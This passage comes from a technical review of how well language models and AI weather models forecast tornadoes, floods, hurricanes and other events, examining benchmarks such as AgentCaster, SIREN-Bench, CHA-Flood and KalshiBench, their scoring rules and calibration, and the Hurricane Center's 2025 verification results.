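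The flaw doesn't account for the gap between the language models and the experts, however. Chen's false alarm figures imply that the Storm Prediction Center left 11 of the 22 quiet days blank, while GPT-5 at its minimal setting left 6 blank. On the other 18 days, the scores work out at about 14.5% for the experts and 6.2% for GPT-5. An empty map would identify no danger on those days, so GPT-5 did find some, though less than half as much as the experts by this measure.

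The three 30% days, March 14, March 15 and April 2, account for 90 of the 204 points, or 44%. On March 14, which had 104 tornado reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly matched the experts, scoring 9.45% to their 9.51%. On March 15, which had 87 reports, the experts scored 18% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rounded to zero. GPT-4.1 has no score for March 14 because it failed to submit a valid map. Days without a valid map appear not to count toward a model's average, although a missing map during an outbreak would be about the worst failure possible in a real forecasting office.

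The expert score of 18% compares the official outlooks with a map made from the reports themselves, which nobody has in advance. A forecast one band too high or too low earns no credit for that band. The score therefore doesn't mean that the outlooks were wrong 82% of the time. A forecaster could also raise the score by leaving the map empty whenever the risk was small or hard to place. Unlike the Brier score, this score doesn't necessarily give the best result to honest probabilities. Chen published the maps that the language models drew, so other researchers can rescore them against the local base rate.

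Official forecasters can also consult several weather models, satellite images and fresh observations, whereas the language models were given only one run of one model. Some of the gap may therefore come from this extra information rather than from better judgement. A more useful comparison would have been with a simple rule, or a specialised network like the one Snider describes, using the same Rapid Refresh data. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the language models added anything to the physical model's output or lost some of the information in it.

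These results cover models from 2025, the newest of which is GPT-5, and are weak evidence of how a late 2026 model would do with the same maps. Rerunning the same 40 days with newer models wouldn't be a clean test, because their training data may include reports of the March 2025 outbreaks. AgentCaster can also run live on each day's new data, which would avoid this problem.

### SIREN-Bench: from identifying a storm to responding to it

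SIREN-Bench covers more of the warning chain than AgentCaster but tests each part in less depth. Ni and colleagues published it in July 2026, with 19 kinds of task across 12 families of hazard. The questions are about the type of event, its physical causes, its location, how long it will last, how many people it will injure, and what instructions the public should receive.

The researchers compared five existing weather agents with their own system, SIREN, which can draw on cases from earlier years. One version of SIREN retrieves up to six similar cases as examples. Another practises on a few old cases and writes advice for itself. A third, SIREN-Modeling, trains a small statistical model on the old records. Ni and colleagues ran every agent with three language models. The table gives the best result in each category from any combination of agent and language model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

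| Task | Questions | Best existing agent | Best version of SIREN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify and explain the event | 64 | 0.534 | 0.544 |
| Predict its place, timing and severity | 160 | 0.260 | 0.285 |
| Estimate injuries, damage and outages | 192 | 0.479 | 0.530 |
| Choose warnings and responses | 160 | 0.269 | 0.554 |

Prediction has the lowest scores, and past cases helped it much less than they helped decisions about warnings. With Qwen3.7-Plus as the language model, retrieving old cases raised SIREN's score for decisions from 0.253 to 0.537, but its score for prediction only from 0.226 to 0.230. A likely reason is that official instructions for similar storms resemble one another, so an old warning shows what a new one should contain but not where the next storm will go. Tornadoes, fires and high winds were among the harder hazards in that version. Ni and colleagues suggest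 this is because these hazards develop quickly or strike small areas.

The scores for injuries and damage need care. For a true figure y and an answer ŷ, the formula is

score = 1/(1 + |ŷ − y|/|y|)

Suppose a storm does $1 million of damage. An answer of $10 million scores 0.10, while an answer of $100,000 scores 0.53, although both are wrong by a factor of ten. An answer of zero scores 0.50 for any storm that did damage. On such questions, an agent that always answered "none" would do better than the 0.479 that the best existing agent averaged over the whole category. An empty map scores well in AgentCaster for a similar reason. Both scores penalize understating a disaster too lightly for a warning service, so tuning a system to raise them could make it more dangerous.

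Each of the remaining 24 questions links four tasks in a chain, from identifying an event to choosing a response. Ni and colleagues ran the chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the best version of SIREN averaged 0.379. It scored 0.167 on the prediction step, equivalent to four right answers out of 24. The best existing agents scored 0.125, equivalent to three, so the difference is too small to support a ranking on that step. In that SIREN version's results, chains with better early answers tended to have better later ones, though most of these associations were weak.

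The language models may have memorized the answers. Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways a test can leak information about the future. In feature leakage, the data supplied with a question contain information from after the decision time. In parametric leakage, the outcome was in the model's training data. Ni and colleagues checked the wording of their questions for clues to the answers, which guards against feature leakage. But the answers come from public government records of 2021, and the models date from 2026. For example, a question about a hurricane in Louisiana at the end of August 2021 refers to Hurricane Ida, and a 2026 model's training data almost certainly included text about Ida.

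Remembering events from training would normally raise a model's scores, so it is unlikely to explain the low scores for prediction. The same models may do worse still on a new storm. A direct test would be to ask the same kinds of questions about events that happened after the models' training ended and see whether the scores fall.

The results also come from small, cheap models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.7-Plus). Each configuration was run only once, and no human forecasters were tested for comparison. Another language model marked the written answers, and human reviewers found its judgements reasonable 74% of the time for warnings and response assignments and 67% for physical explanations. SIREN-Bench shows that mid-2026 agents using these models had serious weaknesses, but how a frontier model would do is still unknown.

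### CHA-Flood: choosing the settings of a flood model

In *Community HydroAgent*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built CHA-Flood, which uses a language model to judge roughly what flood to expect from a coming storm before running a hydrological model. A hydrological model calculates how rain becomes river flow, but its parameters, such as how much water the soil holds, suit some floods better than others. Experienced river forecasters make this preliminary judgement by remembering similar storms, a skill that computers mostly lack.

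The preparation involves no language model. The researchers sorted 113 floods on the South Yamhill River in Oregon, from 1995 to 2019, into five classes by size. They fitted the hydrological model to each class separately, which gave five sets of parameters. A new flood then goes through these steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the storm and extracts six features: total rainfall, duration, greatest short-term intensity, wetness of the ground, type of event and initial river flow.
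2. An ordinary program compares these features with past floods on a 13-point scale and returns the five most similar.
3. The language model considers how the new storm differs from those five and states a range for the peak flow and another for the total volume of water. A check rejects ranges that are physically implausible, such as a peak below the river's initial flow.
4. The hydrological model runs five times, once with each set of parameters.
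5. A fixed rule keeps the runs whose peak and volume both fall inside the language model's ranges, and selects the one whose volume is closest to the middle.

The system then updates the forecast as measurements arrive and drafts a bulletin. It stops at three points for a forecaster's approval.

A flood in March 2022, for example, was described as 120 millimetres of rain over 87 hours on moderately wet ground. GPT-5.4 predicted a peak between 220 and 330 cubic metres a second, which pointed to the middle flood class. The parameters for that class would have put the peak 14.9% too low. But the system selected the run that used the next class up, which also fell inside both ranges and put the peak only 1.2% below the actual 294 cubic metres a second. The stated rule doesn't fully explain that choice, because in the published figures the original run's volume was slightly nearer the middle of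 the range.

### Reading a flood score

Hydrologists often compare a simulated flood with the measured one using the Kling-Gupta efficiency, or KGE:

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²)

Here r is the correlation between simulated and measured flow over time, α is the ratio of their standard deviations (simulated over measured), and β is the ratio of their means. A perfect simulation has all three equal to 1 and a KGE of 1. If the correlation is 0.9 and the simulated flow varies 20% too little and averages 10% too high, the KGE is 1 − √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.76. A flat line at the river's true average flow gets 1 − √2, or about −0.41, so a simulation with a negative KGE is worse than that flat line only if its KGE is below −0.41.

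*AIFL* (2026) describes a specialised neural network that forecasts daily river flow, and reports a median of 0.66 on a close variant of this score across 2,003 river basins. This is only a rough comparison, because CHA-Flood's main trial replays selected floods on one river.

The KGE measures how well a forecast matches the whole rise and fall of a flood. It doesn't assess probabilities or give special weight to whether the water reaches the level at which people have to leave. A forecast can have a respectable KGE and still be wrong about whether the water will overtop a levee.

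### What the language model added to the flood forecasts

Yang and colleagues held back 14 floods from 2020 to 2024 for testing. The measured peak fell inside GPT-5.4's range, or within 5% of it, for 10 of them, and the measured volume did for 11. With so few floods, the true success rate for peaks could be anywhere from roughly 45% to 88%. The ranges were fairly narrow, with a median width of 39% of the measured peak.

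To find out how much the language model contributed, the researchers tested two versions without its ranges. One used the full spread of the five similar floods instead. The other dropped the classes and ran the hydrological model with a single set of parameters. The researchers also repeated the main comparison with five language models on all 129 floods in the archive, removing each flood's own record from the library when testing it.

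| How the parameters were chosen | Median KGE, 14 floods | Median KGE, 129 floods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model's ranges | 0.818 (GPT-5.4) | 0.723 to 0.753 (five models) |
| Full spread of the five similar floods | 0.679 | 0.662 |
| One set of parameters for every flood | 0.618 | – |

This comparison removes only the language model from the system, which makes it better evidence than most agent research provides. The system performed better with each of the five language models than without one. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the models' reasoning.

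The comparison doesn't establish that, because the baseline is weak. For peak flow, the full spread of the five similar floods is between 1.6 and 8.6 times as wide as GPT-5.4's range, so it often fails to rule out unsuitable parameters. A simple formula could also produce a narrower range, for example by averaging the five peaks and allowing 20% either side. If that worked as well as GPT-5.4's range, the benefit would come from the narrowing, which wouldn't require a language model.

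A narrow range also does harm when it is wrong. In one of the 14 floods, the river peaked at 455 cubic metres a second, while GPT-5.4 had predicted 220 to 320. The KGE fell to 0.589, below both versions without a language model. All five language models had their lowest success rates, between 27% and 53%, on the class of largest floods. They all badly underestimated the biggest flood in the archive, which peaked in 1996 at 1,326 cubic metres a second, nearly twice the next highest. The method relies on similar cases, so it has little evidence to use for floods without precedent, which are the ones people most need to be warned about.

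The system did worse on other rivers. On the Smith River in California, using the language model's ranges lowered the median KGE from 0.633 to 0.561. On the Mission River in Texas, the ranges missed the peak in all eight floods. The median KGE there rose from −1.59 to −1.17, still far below the score for always predicting the average flow. Yang and colleagues conclude that each river needs its own rules and local knowledge.

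### Repeat runs and newer models

CHA-Flood can give different forecasts for the same storm because the language model may state a different range each time. In ten runs of each of the 14 floods, GPT-5.4 led to the same parameters every time for seven floods. For the other seven, the best and worst KGE differed by 0.11 to 0.72. For a flood in February 2021, two of the ten runs included the parameters for the largest class, and the KGE dropped from 0.67 to −0.05. The four other models from the original comparison were less consistent, each leading to the same parameters in every run for at most three floods.

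On September 17 and 18, 2026, the researchers added eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3, and ran each model three times on each flood. All eight completed the workflow. Their typical KGE ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, compared with 0.79 for GPT-5.4 and 0.69 to 0.78 for the other older models. The version with no language model had scored 0.679 on the same floods, so some models had almost no advantage over it.

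Newer models brought no obvious improvement. One possible reason is that even with a perfect range, the choice is limited to the same five sets of parameters. Another is that 14 floods are too few to reveal a modest difference. Three runs are also too few to judge consistency well, so a service using GPT-6 Astra this way would need to repeat each forecast many times to learn how much it varies.

### Forecasting alone or directing a physical model

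The tests differ too much to show that language models forecast badly alone and well with a physical model. They cover different hazards and use different scores, and AgentCaster's models are about a year older than most of CHA-Flood's. The flood descriptions also came from historical records and included the total rainfall, an advantage that tornado forecasters lack and that a flood forecaster would have had only as an uncertain prediction.

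A language model's bad judgement can cause a larger error in AgentCaster than in CHA-Flood. AgentCaster allows a model to draw a risk area 400 kilometres from the danger. In CHA-Flood, the model can only influence the choice among five simulations, all of which use the same equations for soil and river. This limits the error, but it can still be harmful, as the February 2021 flood showed.

SIREN-Bench allows a closer comparison, because the same language models answered the same prediction questions with and without a statistical model that they had trained. The score rose from 0.226 to 0.277 with Qwen3.7-Plus and from 0.227 to 0.238 with GPT-5.4 mini, but fell from 0.263 to 0.241 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A numerical tool evidently helps only if the language model builds or chooses a good one and relies on its output in the right cases.

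A language model can also build a forecasting system that then runs without it. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 to correct a European AI weather model known to badly underestimate hurricane winds. One scientist specified the goal, the data and the scoring. Over a few hours, the language model designed 112 input features, trained the correction on storms from 2016 to 2024 and evaluated it on 70 storms from 2025.

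The correction cut the average error in maximum wind speed from 28.9 knots to 10.8. In the North Atlantic and East Pacific, the corrected forecasts had an average error of 11.0 knots, against 10.7 for the official forecasts, a difference well within the uncertainty. The comparison slightly disadvantages the official forecasters, who have to issue their forecasts earlier. For storms that strengthened rapidly, both the corrected and the official forecasts were too low by nearly 20 knots on average.

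This arrangement avoids the inconsistency of CHA-Flood, since the finished correction is a fixed program that experts can test on any number of past storms. Errors can still enter while the language model is building the program. If it had let some 2025 data into the training, the results would have looked excellent without showing whether the correction worked, so the human check is very important. Allen and colleagues report that they verified the outputs rigorously, and that Claude Fable 5 tended to produce overcomplicated solutions until they told it to simplify.

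A fair test would use the same events and the same language model throughout. It would score the language model alone, the physical model with a simple rule, the language model and physical model together, and a human forecaster with the physical model. Most of what this test needs already exists for tornadoes. AgentCaster can run on each day's new data, the official outlooks provide the human forecasts, and specialised networks can provide the forecasts made without a language model.

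## Tests of whether language models know how likely they are to be right

Forty days of tornado maps can't show whether events that a language model gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. General forecasting tests come closer, because the same model answers hundreds or thousands of questions. Those questions are mostly about sports, politics and business, though, and very few are about weather.

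Most of these tests summarise calibration as the expected calibration error, or ECE. Evaluators group forecasts with similar stated probabilities and average the gaps between the stated probability and the observed frequency:

ECE = Σ w_k |p_k − q_k|

The symbols are the same as in the breakdown of the Brier score. An ECE of 0.10 means the probabilities are off by ten percentage points on average.

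### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, December 2025) introduced KalshiBench, 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events. The answers became known in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each model had to answer yes or no and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Nel reports calibration errors from 0.120 to 0.395, and answers given with more than 90% confidence were wrong 27% of the time.

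| Model | Correct answers | Average confidence | Reported ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.297 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.395 |

The largest errors seem to come partly from a misread instruction. Models were supposed to give the chance of "yes", so a model that was 95% sure of "no" should have written 5. GPT-5.2 wrote a number below 50 only once in 300 questions. It can't have answered "yes" to all the others, because only 40% of the events happened, yet 65% of its answers were right. It must often have answered "no" and then given its confidence in that answer, which was scored as a high chance of "yes".

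Comparing average confidence with the share of correct answers avoids this problem. By that measure, GPT-5.2 was overconfident by about 15 points, not 40. The misreading also casts doubt on Nel's finding that four of the five models did worse than someone who always states the base rate. The 27% figure is more reliable because it depends on whether each answer was right.

Claude Opus 4.5 gave probabilities across the whole scale, so its results are easier to interpret. It gave 36 events a chance below 10%, averaging about 5%, but seven of them (19%) happened. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to luck. This would worry a warning service more than most errors, because the model had nearly ruled those events out.

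Nel also concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, but the main evidence is GPT-5.2's inflated error, and Nel didn't test the same model with and without extended reasoning. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, found that more reasoning generally improved calibration. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

### Live tests up to December 2026

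Another test from the autumn of 2025 gave much better results. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, which scored 23 models on 1,367 events settled before October 11, 2025. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.042 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.041, compared with 0.069 for the betting market's prices. Unlike KalshiBench, which supplied only the question and its rules, Prophet Arena also gave the models recent news and the current market price, so they already had a reasonable probability to start from.

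An average error of four percentage points is good for sports results, which made up 76% of Prophet Arena's events, but it would be poor for tornadoes, whose daily base rate peaks at about 2%.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi prediction markets without showing them the prices. Each model made forecasts at five times between a market's opening and closing, and each forecast was compared with the price at that time. Seven of the ten models beat the market on near-even questions. All ten did worse than the market when it put the chance below 10% or above 90%, with squared errors 1.7 to 2.7 times as large. They also fell behind the market as the closing date approached. Severe weather combines both difficulties, because the event is usually unlikely and the evidence changes by the hour. However, the results have no error bars, and the models date from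 late 2025 and early 2026.

Overall accuracy has improved quickly since then. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. In the spring of 2026, superforecasters still beat the best AI on questions from prediction markets, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 (lower is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters across the whole benchmark. Cassi's system searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to combine them.

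Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how the same people would do on newer questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem. ForecastBench supplies the market price with each market question, and by August 11, 442 of its forecasters had scored worse than that price and none had reliably beaten it. No such price is available for most floods.

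FutureEval, a series of tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, gives people and AI systems the same new questions, so it doesn't rely on the old human baseline. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

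Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, and argues that researchers now need to learn how much AI forecasting worsens on less familiar kinds of question. The little evidence on weather isn't encouraging, though most of it is old. Claude Opus 4.5 answered seven of KalshiBench's nine climate and weather questions correctly, but its Brier score of 0.229 was slightly worse than the 0.222 it would have scored by always giving the questions' base rate. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on seven categories of question and found the largest errors on environment and weather. When the Prophet Arena researchers asked models about past events, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout said they recognised weather events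 from before their training cutoffs, but nearly all of their recollections were wrong.

### Growth that suddenly breaks

A model can do well on yes-or-no questions and still be badly wrong about how large something will get. Merrill and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with about 30 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. For each forecast, a model gave five numbers that it estimated the outcome had a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below. The researchers scored these forecasts with the CRPS and ranked the models by an index of general capability. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse.

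Their cleanest experiment used simulated epidemics. Each day's new infections came from

new infections = β × S × I / N

where N is the population, S the number of people who can still catch the disease, I the number infected and β the rate of spread. A fraction γ of the infected recover each day. At first S is almost equal to N, so the number infected grows by a factor of about 1 + β − γ a day. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, both within the ranges that the researchers used, that is 20% a day, enough to multiply infections by 237 in a month. Somewhere between day 70 and day 149, a simulated public health measure cuts β by 30% to 70%, and cases peak and decline.

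The models saw 60 days of rising numbers, without being told what the numbers represented, and forecast up to 210 days further. More capable models tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.62). In a control experiment, the numbers grew by a steady amount before a similar drop, and more capable models tended to be more accurate (correlation +0.61). A drop alone therefore doesn't make more capable models less accurate.

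The paper's appendices are inconsistent about the control. Its correlation is given as +0.52 in one and described as null in another, though no version shows capable models doing worse. The researchers didn't test fast growth that never breaks, so the experiment can't establish that the combination is necessary. The correlations are between rankings, so they don't measure how much worse the capable models were.

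Merrill and colleagues attribute the effect to the top of the range. The more capable models identified the exponential growth and raised their upper numbers accordingly, while their lower numbers barely changed. The researchers scored the 90% number with pinball loss, which adds 0.1 for each case by which the outcome falls below that number and 0.9 for each case by which it rises above. Suppose one model puts the number at 2,000 and another at 20,000. If growth stops and only 500 cases occur, the lower forecast has a loss of 150 and the higher one 1,950. If growth continues and cases reach 15,000, the lower forecast has a loss of 11,700 and the higher one 500. In this example, the higher forecast does better on average if growth continues more than about 14% of the time.

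### Measles, influenza and Llama

The researchers designed the simulated epidemics to change direction. To test whether the effect appears without such selection, they used US measles counts from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, and included every season in every state with adequate data, 1,339 in all. Models saw 12 weeks of counts. More capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead, with a correlation of +0.64 between capability and performance. That advantage had disappeared by eight weeks, and at 20 weeks more capable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.41.

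This result is less certain than the simulated one. Leaving out three similar models from Mistral weakens the 16-week correlation from about −0.4 to −0.2, and a correlation that weak could be due to chance. Merrill and colleagues also found correlations between −0.54 and −0.67 for COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation, but they chose those cases because the growth trend had already broken.

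The study found no such effect for influenza. The correlations were +0.14 for recent American surveillance data and +0.22 for historical epidemics, neither distinguishable from zero. The researchers attribute this to flu's less explosive growth. But the historical test included only seven models, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be distinguishable from zero, and the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

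Models from different companies differ in both size and training. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Every version continued the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 steadily growing series. The table gives the CRPS for forecasts 210 days ahead, and lower scores are better. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme results.

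| Version of Llama 3.1 | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Steady growth, trimmed mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70B, before post-training | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70B, after post-training | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405B, before post-training | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405B, after post-training | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

The epidemic forecasts got worse with model size and with post-training, and much worse with both. The versions differed little at 16 days ahead. The simulated populations never exceeded a million, so a simple check against that limit would reject the forecasts that produced an error of 3.6 × 10¹⁶ people, but it would still accept a forecast of 900,000 cases when the true number would be 500.

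### Telling the model what the numbers are

Anyone who knows that a series counts infections also knows that it can't grow forever. Adding one sentence saying that the measles figures described a communicable disease moved the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models with enough usable answers. For COVID-19, naming the country and start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Part of that change may reflect memorization, since those details identify an epidemic that the models' training data probably covered.

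For hyperinflation, naming the country and period made no difference. Four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions, so a lack of historical knowledge didn't cause the errors. Given only a general description of one series from Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stop the rise, but it still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. A general warning that the trend might not continue didn't help with COVID-19 or hyperinflation either.

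### Why yes-or-no scores pointed the other way

In another part of the study, which used simulated strategy games, the researchers scored the same forecasts in two ways. More capable models did worse under the CRPS (−0.51), but better (+0.50) when the researchers converted the forecast ranges into the chance of exceeding one middling value and applied the Brier score.

Both can be true because a model can give a small probability to an enormous number. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of more than 100,000 cases, and 1,000 occur. At each level between 2,000 and 100,000, a 10% chance of exceeding it gives a Brier score of only 0.1², or 0.01. The CRPS adds up these scores over all 98,000 levels, which comes to 980 cases.

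The measles data complicate the conclusion that more capable models are worse in the upper tail. At 16 weeks, these models had better Brier scores at every threshold tested, from levels that 90% of outcomes exceeded to levels that only 10% did. Across all models, outcomes fell below the 90th-percentile forecasts only 21% of the time on average, so most of these forecasts were too low. More capable models came closer to the correct 90%. Their poor CRPS results presumably came from a minority of huge overestimates. Several models had average errors above 100,000 cases.

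### From epidemics to rivers and aftershocks

A rising river partly follows the epidemic pattern. Its flow can climb faster and faster as tributaries add water, then drop when the rain stops or a levee upstream breaks. Aftershocks fit less well, since their rate normally declines from the start and the surprise comes when a large one sets off a new burst. A daily tornado outlook isn't a growing series. Merrill and colleagues tested neither rivers nor aftershocks, so applying their result to either is a conjecture.

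The models that made the epidemic forecasts also had to extrapolate from numbers alone, which an agent with a physical model doesn't have to do. In CHA-Flood, which uses a hydrological model, all five language models made the opposite error and badly underestimated the largest flood. The language models in AgentCaster did overstate tornado risk, but they were reading weather maps, so the similarity to the epidemic forecasts may be a coincidence.

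The relevant score depends on what someone has to decide. If a town evacuates whenever its river is likely to pass 5 metres, the score at a single threshold matters most, and capable models did better on that score in the measles data. An engineer deciding how high to build a temporary barrier needs the whole range of the forecast. Overestimating the top of that range would waste sandbags and time, while underestimating it could cause people to drown, but the CRPS penalises both errors by distance alone.

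Researchers could test directly whether the epidemic result also holds for new floods. They would give several language models the same rising river levels, first as bare numbers, then labeled as river levels, then with a hydrological model's forecast, and score the answers both at flood level and over the whole range. If the hydrological model's forecast removed the huge overestimates, the epidemic result would matter little for agents that use such a model.

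### Correcting the probabilities

A common method for correcting consistently wrong probabilities, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, to a record of past forecasts and outcomes:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the stated probability and p′ the corrected one. Changing a moves all the probabilities up or down, and a value of b below 1 makes them less extreme. (Evaluators first have to nudge answers of exactly 0% or 100% inwards, because the formula has no value there.)

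*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) shows how much recalibration can help. When asked whether cancer trials would be completed, a DeepSeek model answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of them. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 for giving the base rate every time. Platt scaling improved the model's score to 0.148. About three quarters of the trials were completed, so the data included many examples of both outcomes.

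Rare hazards don't provide such a record. If b is 1 and only a needs fitting, the standard error of a is roughly 1/√k when events are rare, where k is the number of events in the record, not the number of forecasts. With four tornadoes the standard error is 0.5, which leaves the corrected odds uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 either way. A corrected probability of 2% could be anything from about 0.75% to 5%. Sixteen tornadoes would halve the standard error, if they came from separate outbreaks.

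Applying a correction based on more common events to rare ones is risky. If events a model rates at 30% have happened 10% of the time, adding a = −1.35 to its log-odds corrects the error. The same shift turns a stated 2% into 0.5%, although nobody has checked that the model exaggerates small probabilities in the same way. On KalshiBench, Claude Opus 4.5 instead underestimated unlikely events, and those it rated at 5% happened 19% of the time.

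Weather agencies deal with similar shortages by rerunning a numerical model on decades of past weather. That works less well for a language model, which may have learned the outcomes of famous disasters in training. A correction can also stop working when the model or the conditions change, and Xu and colleagues list calibration under changed conditions among the field's unsolved problems.

Recalibration also needs forecasts that separate likely events from unlikely ones. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), models picked the right result of a football match 49.8% of the time when their stated confidence was lowest and 73.1% when it was highest. A correction could use that confidence even though it wasn't a calibrated probability. *CHAIN* (2026), a method that has language models reason over a structured network of causes and timing, improved calibration and resolution compared with direct questions,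 on average over eight datasets and three models.

### Averaging several forecasts

An ensemble combines several forecasts, from different models or from repeated runs of one. For two probabilities p₁ and p₂, the squared error of their average is

(average of the two squared errors) − (p₁ − p₂)²/4

Averaging forecasts helps only to the extent that they differ, so it doesn't help when two models make the same mistake. If one model gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 30% and the event doesn't happen, their squared errors average 0.05, while the squared error of the combined 20% forecast is 0.04.

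Averaging repeated runs mainly reduces random variation and doesn't correct any bias that all the runs share. In the cancer trial study, the typical spread between runs of the same model was about two percentage points, as large as the highest daily base rate for tornadoes. Averaging 16 independent runs would reduce that variation to about half a point.

Adding more models can make a combined forecast worse. In the summer FutureEval tournament, the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind. Lee and colleagues found that their best pair of models reduced the shortfall against the market from 6.8% to 4.1%.

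Averaging the models' forecasts of a rare hazard can also hide the one forecast that matters. If nine models give a town a 1% chance of a tornado and a tenth gives it 40%, the average is 4.9%. That is just below the 5% at which someone should act if protection costs $1 for every $20 of loss it would prevent. The tenth model may have misread a map, or it may be the only one that used the right sounding. A forecaster could only tell by looking at the information it used.

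## The record of specialised AI weather models in use

Unlike language models, specialised AI weather models have already been tested in live forecasting. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center, the part of the National Weather Service that forecasts tropical storms, began using them in its forecasts. Google DeepMind's model has been the best of them at predicting where storms will go. Forecasters received its predictions before the storms arrived, so anyone can compare them with the official forecasts.

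### DeepMind's hurricane model

Forecasters have usually needed different physical models for a hurricane's path and its strength. A coarse global model handles the large-scale winds that steer the storm well, but strength depends on processes near the centre that require a much finer grid. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a single neural network that forecasts both. It was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and the histories of nearly 5,000 storms. It forecasts up to 15 days ahead on a 28-kilometre grid, and one forecast takes less than a minute on a Google chip. Each run gives a different result, so forecasters can look at many possible outcomes, 50 at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. The developers don't fully understand why such a coarse grid gives good forecasts of wind strength.

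They reported in *Nature* in August 2026 that the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That comparison was a hindcast, a test on past events, and the outcomes of the storms it used, from 2023 and 2024, were already known, so the live forecasts of 2025 are a stronger test.

### How the Hurricane Center compared it with other guidance

The National Hurricane Center tested the new models with its partners before using them for any operational decision, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Forecasters then began using the models in live forecasts during 2025 as they gained experience with them.

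The center scores the AI models by the rules it already used for physical models. Every six hours, forecasters predict a storm's position and maximum wind for eight future times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, staff reconstruct each storm's path and measure how far each forecast position was from it at the forecast time. They compare models only for times when all of them had a forecast. Many models finish running too late for the forecaster to use, so the center takes the previous run, shifts it to match the storm's current position and scores that version. The forecaster therefore had every scored prediction before issuing the official forecast.

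The table gives the average position errors for 2025 from Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, converted to kilometres.

| Days ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 58 | 49 | 51 | 51 |
| 2 | 91 | 77 | 76 | 72 |
| 3 | 151 | 123 | 97 | 84 |
| 4 | 211 | 207 | 144 | 105 |
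| 5 | 312 | 321 | 207 | 162 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the official forecast's from one to three days ahead, and slightly larger at five days. At medium range, the results fit fairly well with the extra day of lead time reported in *Nature*. DeepMind's three-day error was 123 kilometres, compared with two-day errors of 121 kilometres for the main European physical model and 146 for the American global model. Against the official forecast, the gain in lead time at three days was about nine hours.

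Hogsett's statement that the official forecast surpasses any individual model therefore doesn't fit the 2025 results for storm position, though it fits those for wind strength better. In the Atlantic, the official and DeepMind forecasts of wind strength were about equally accurate, both with an average error of 14.6 knots at three days. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's errors were between 8% and 27% larger than the official ones, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made.

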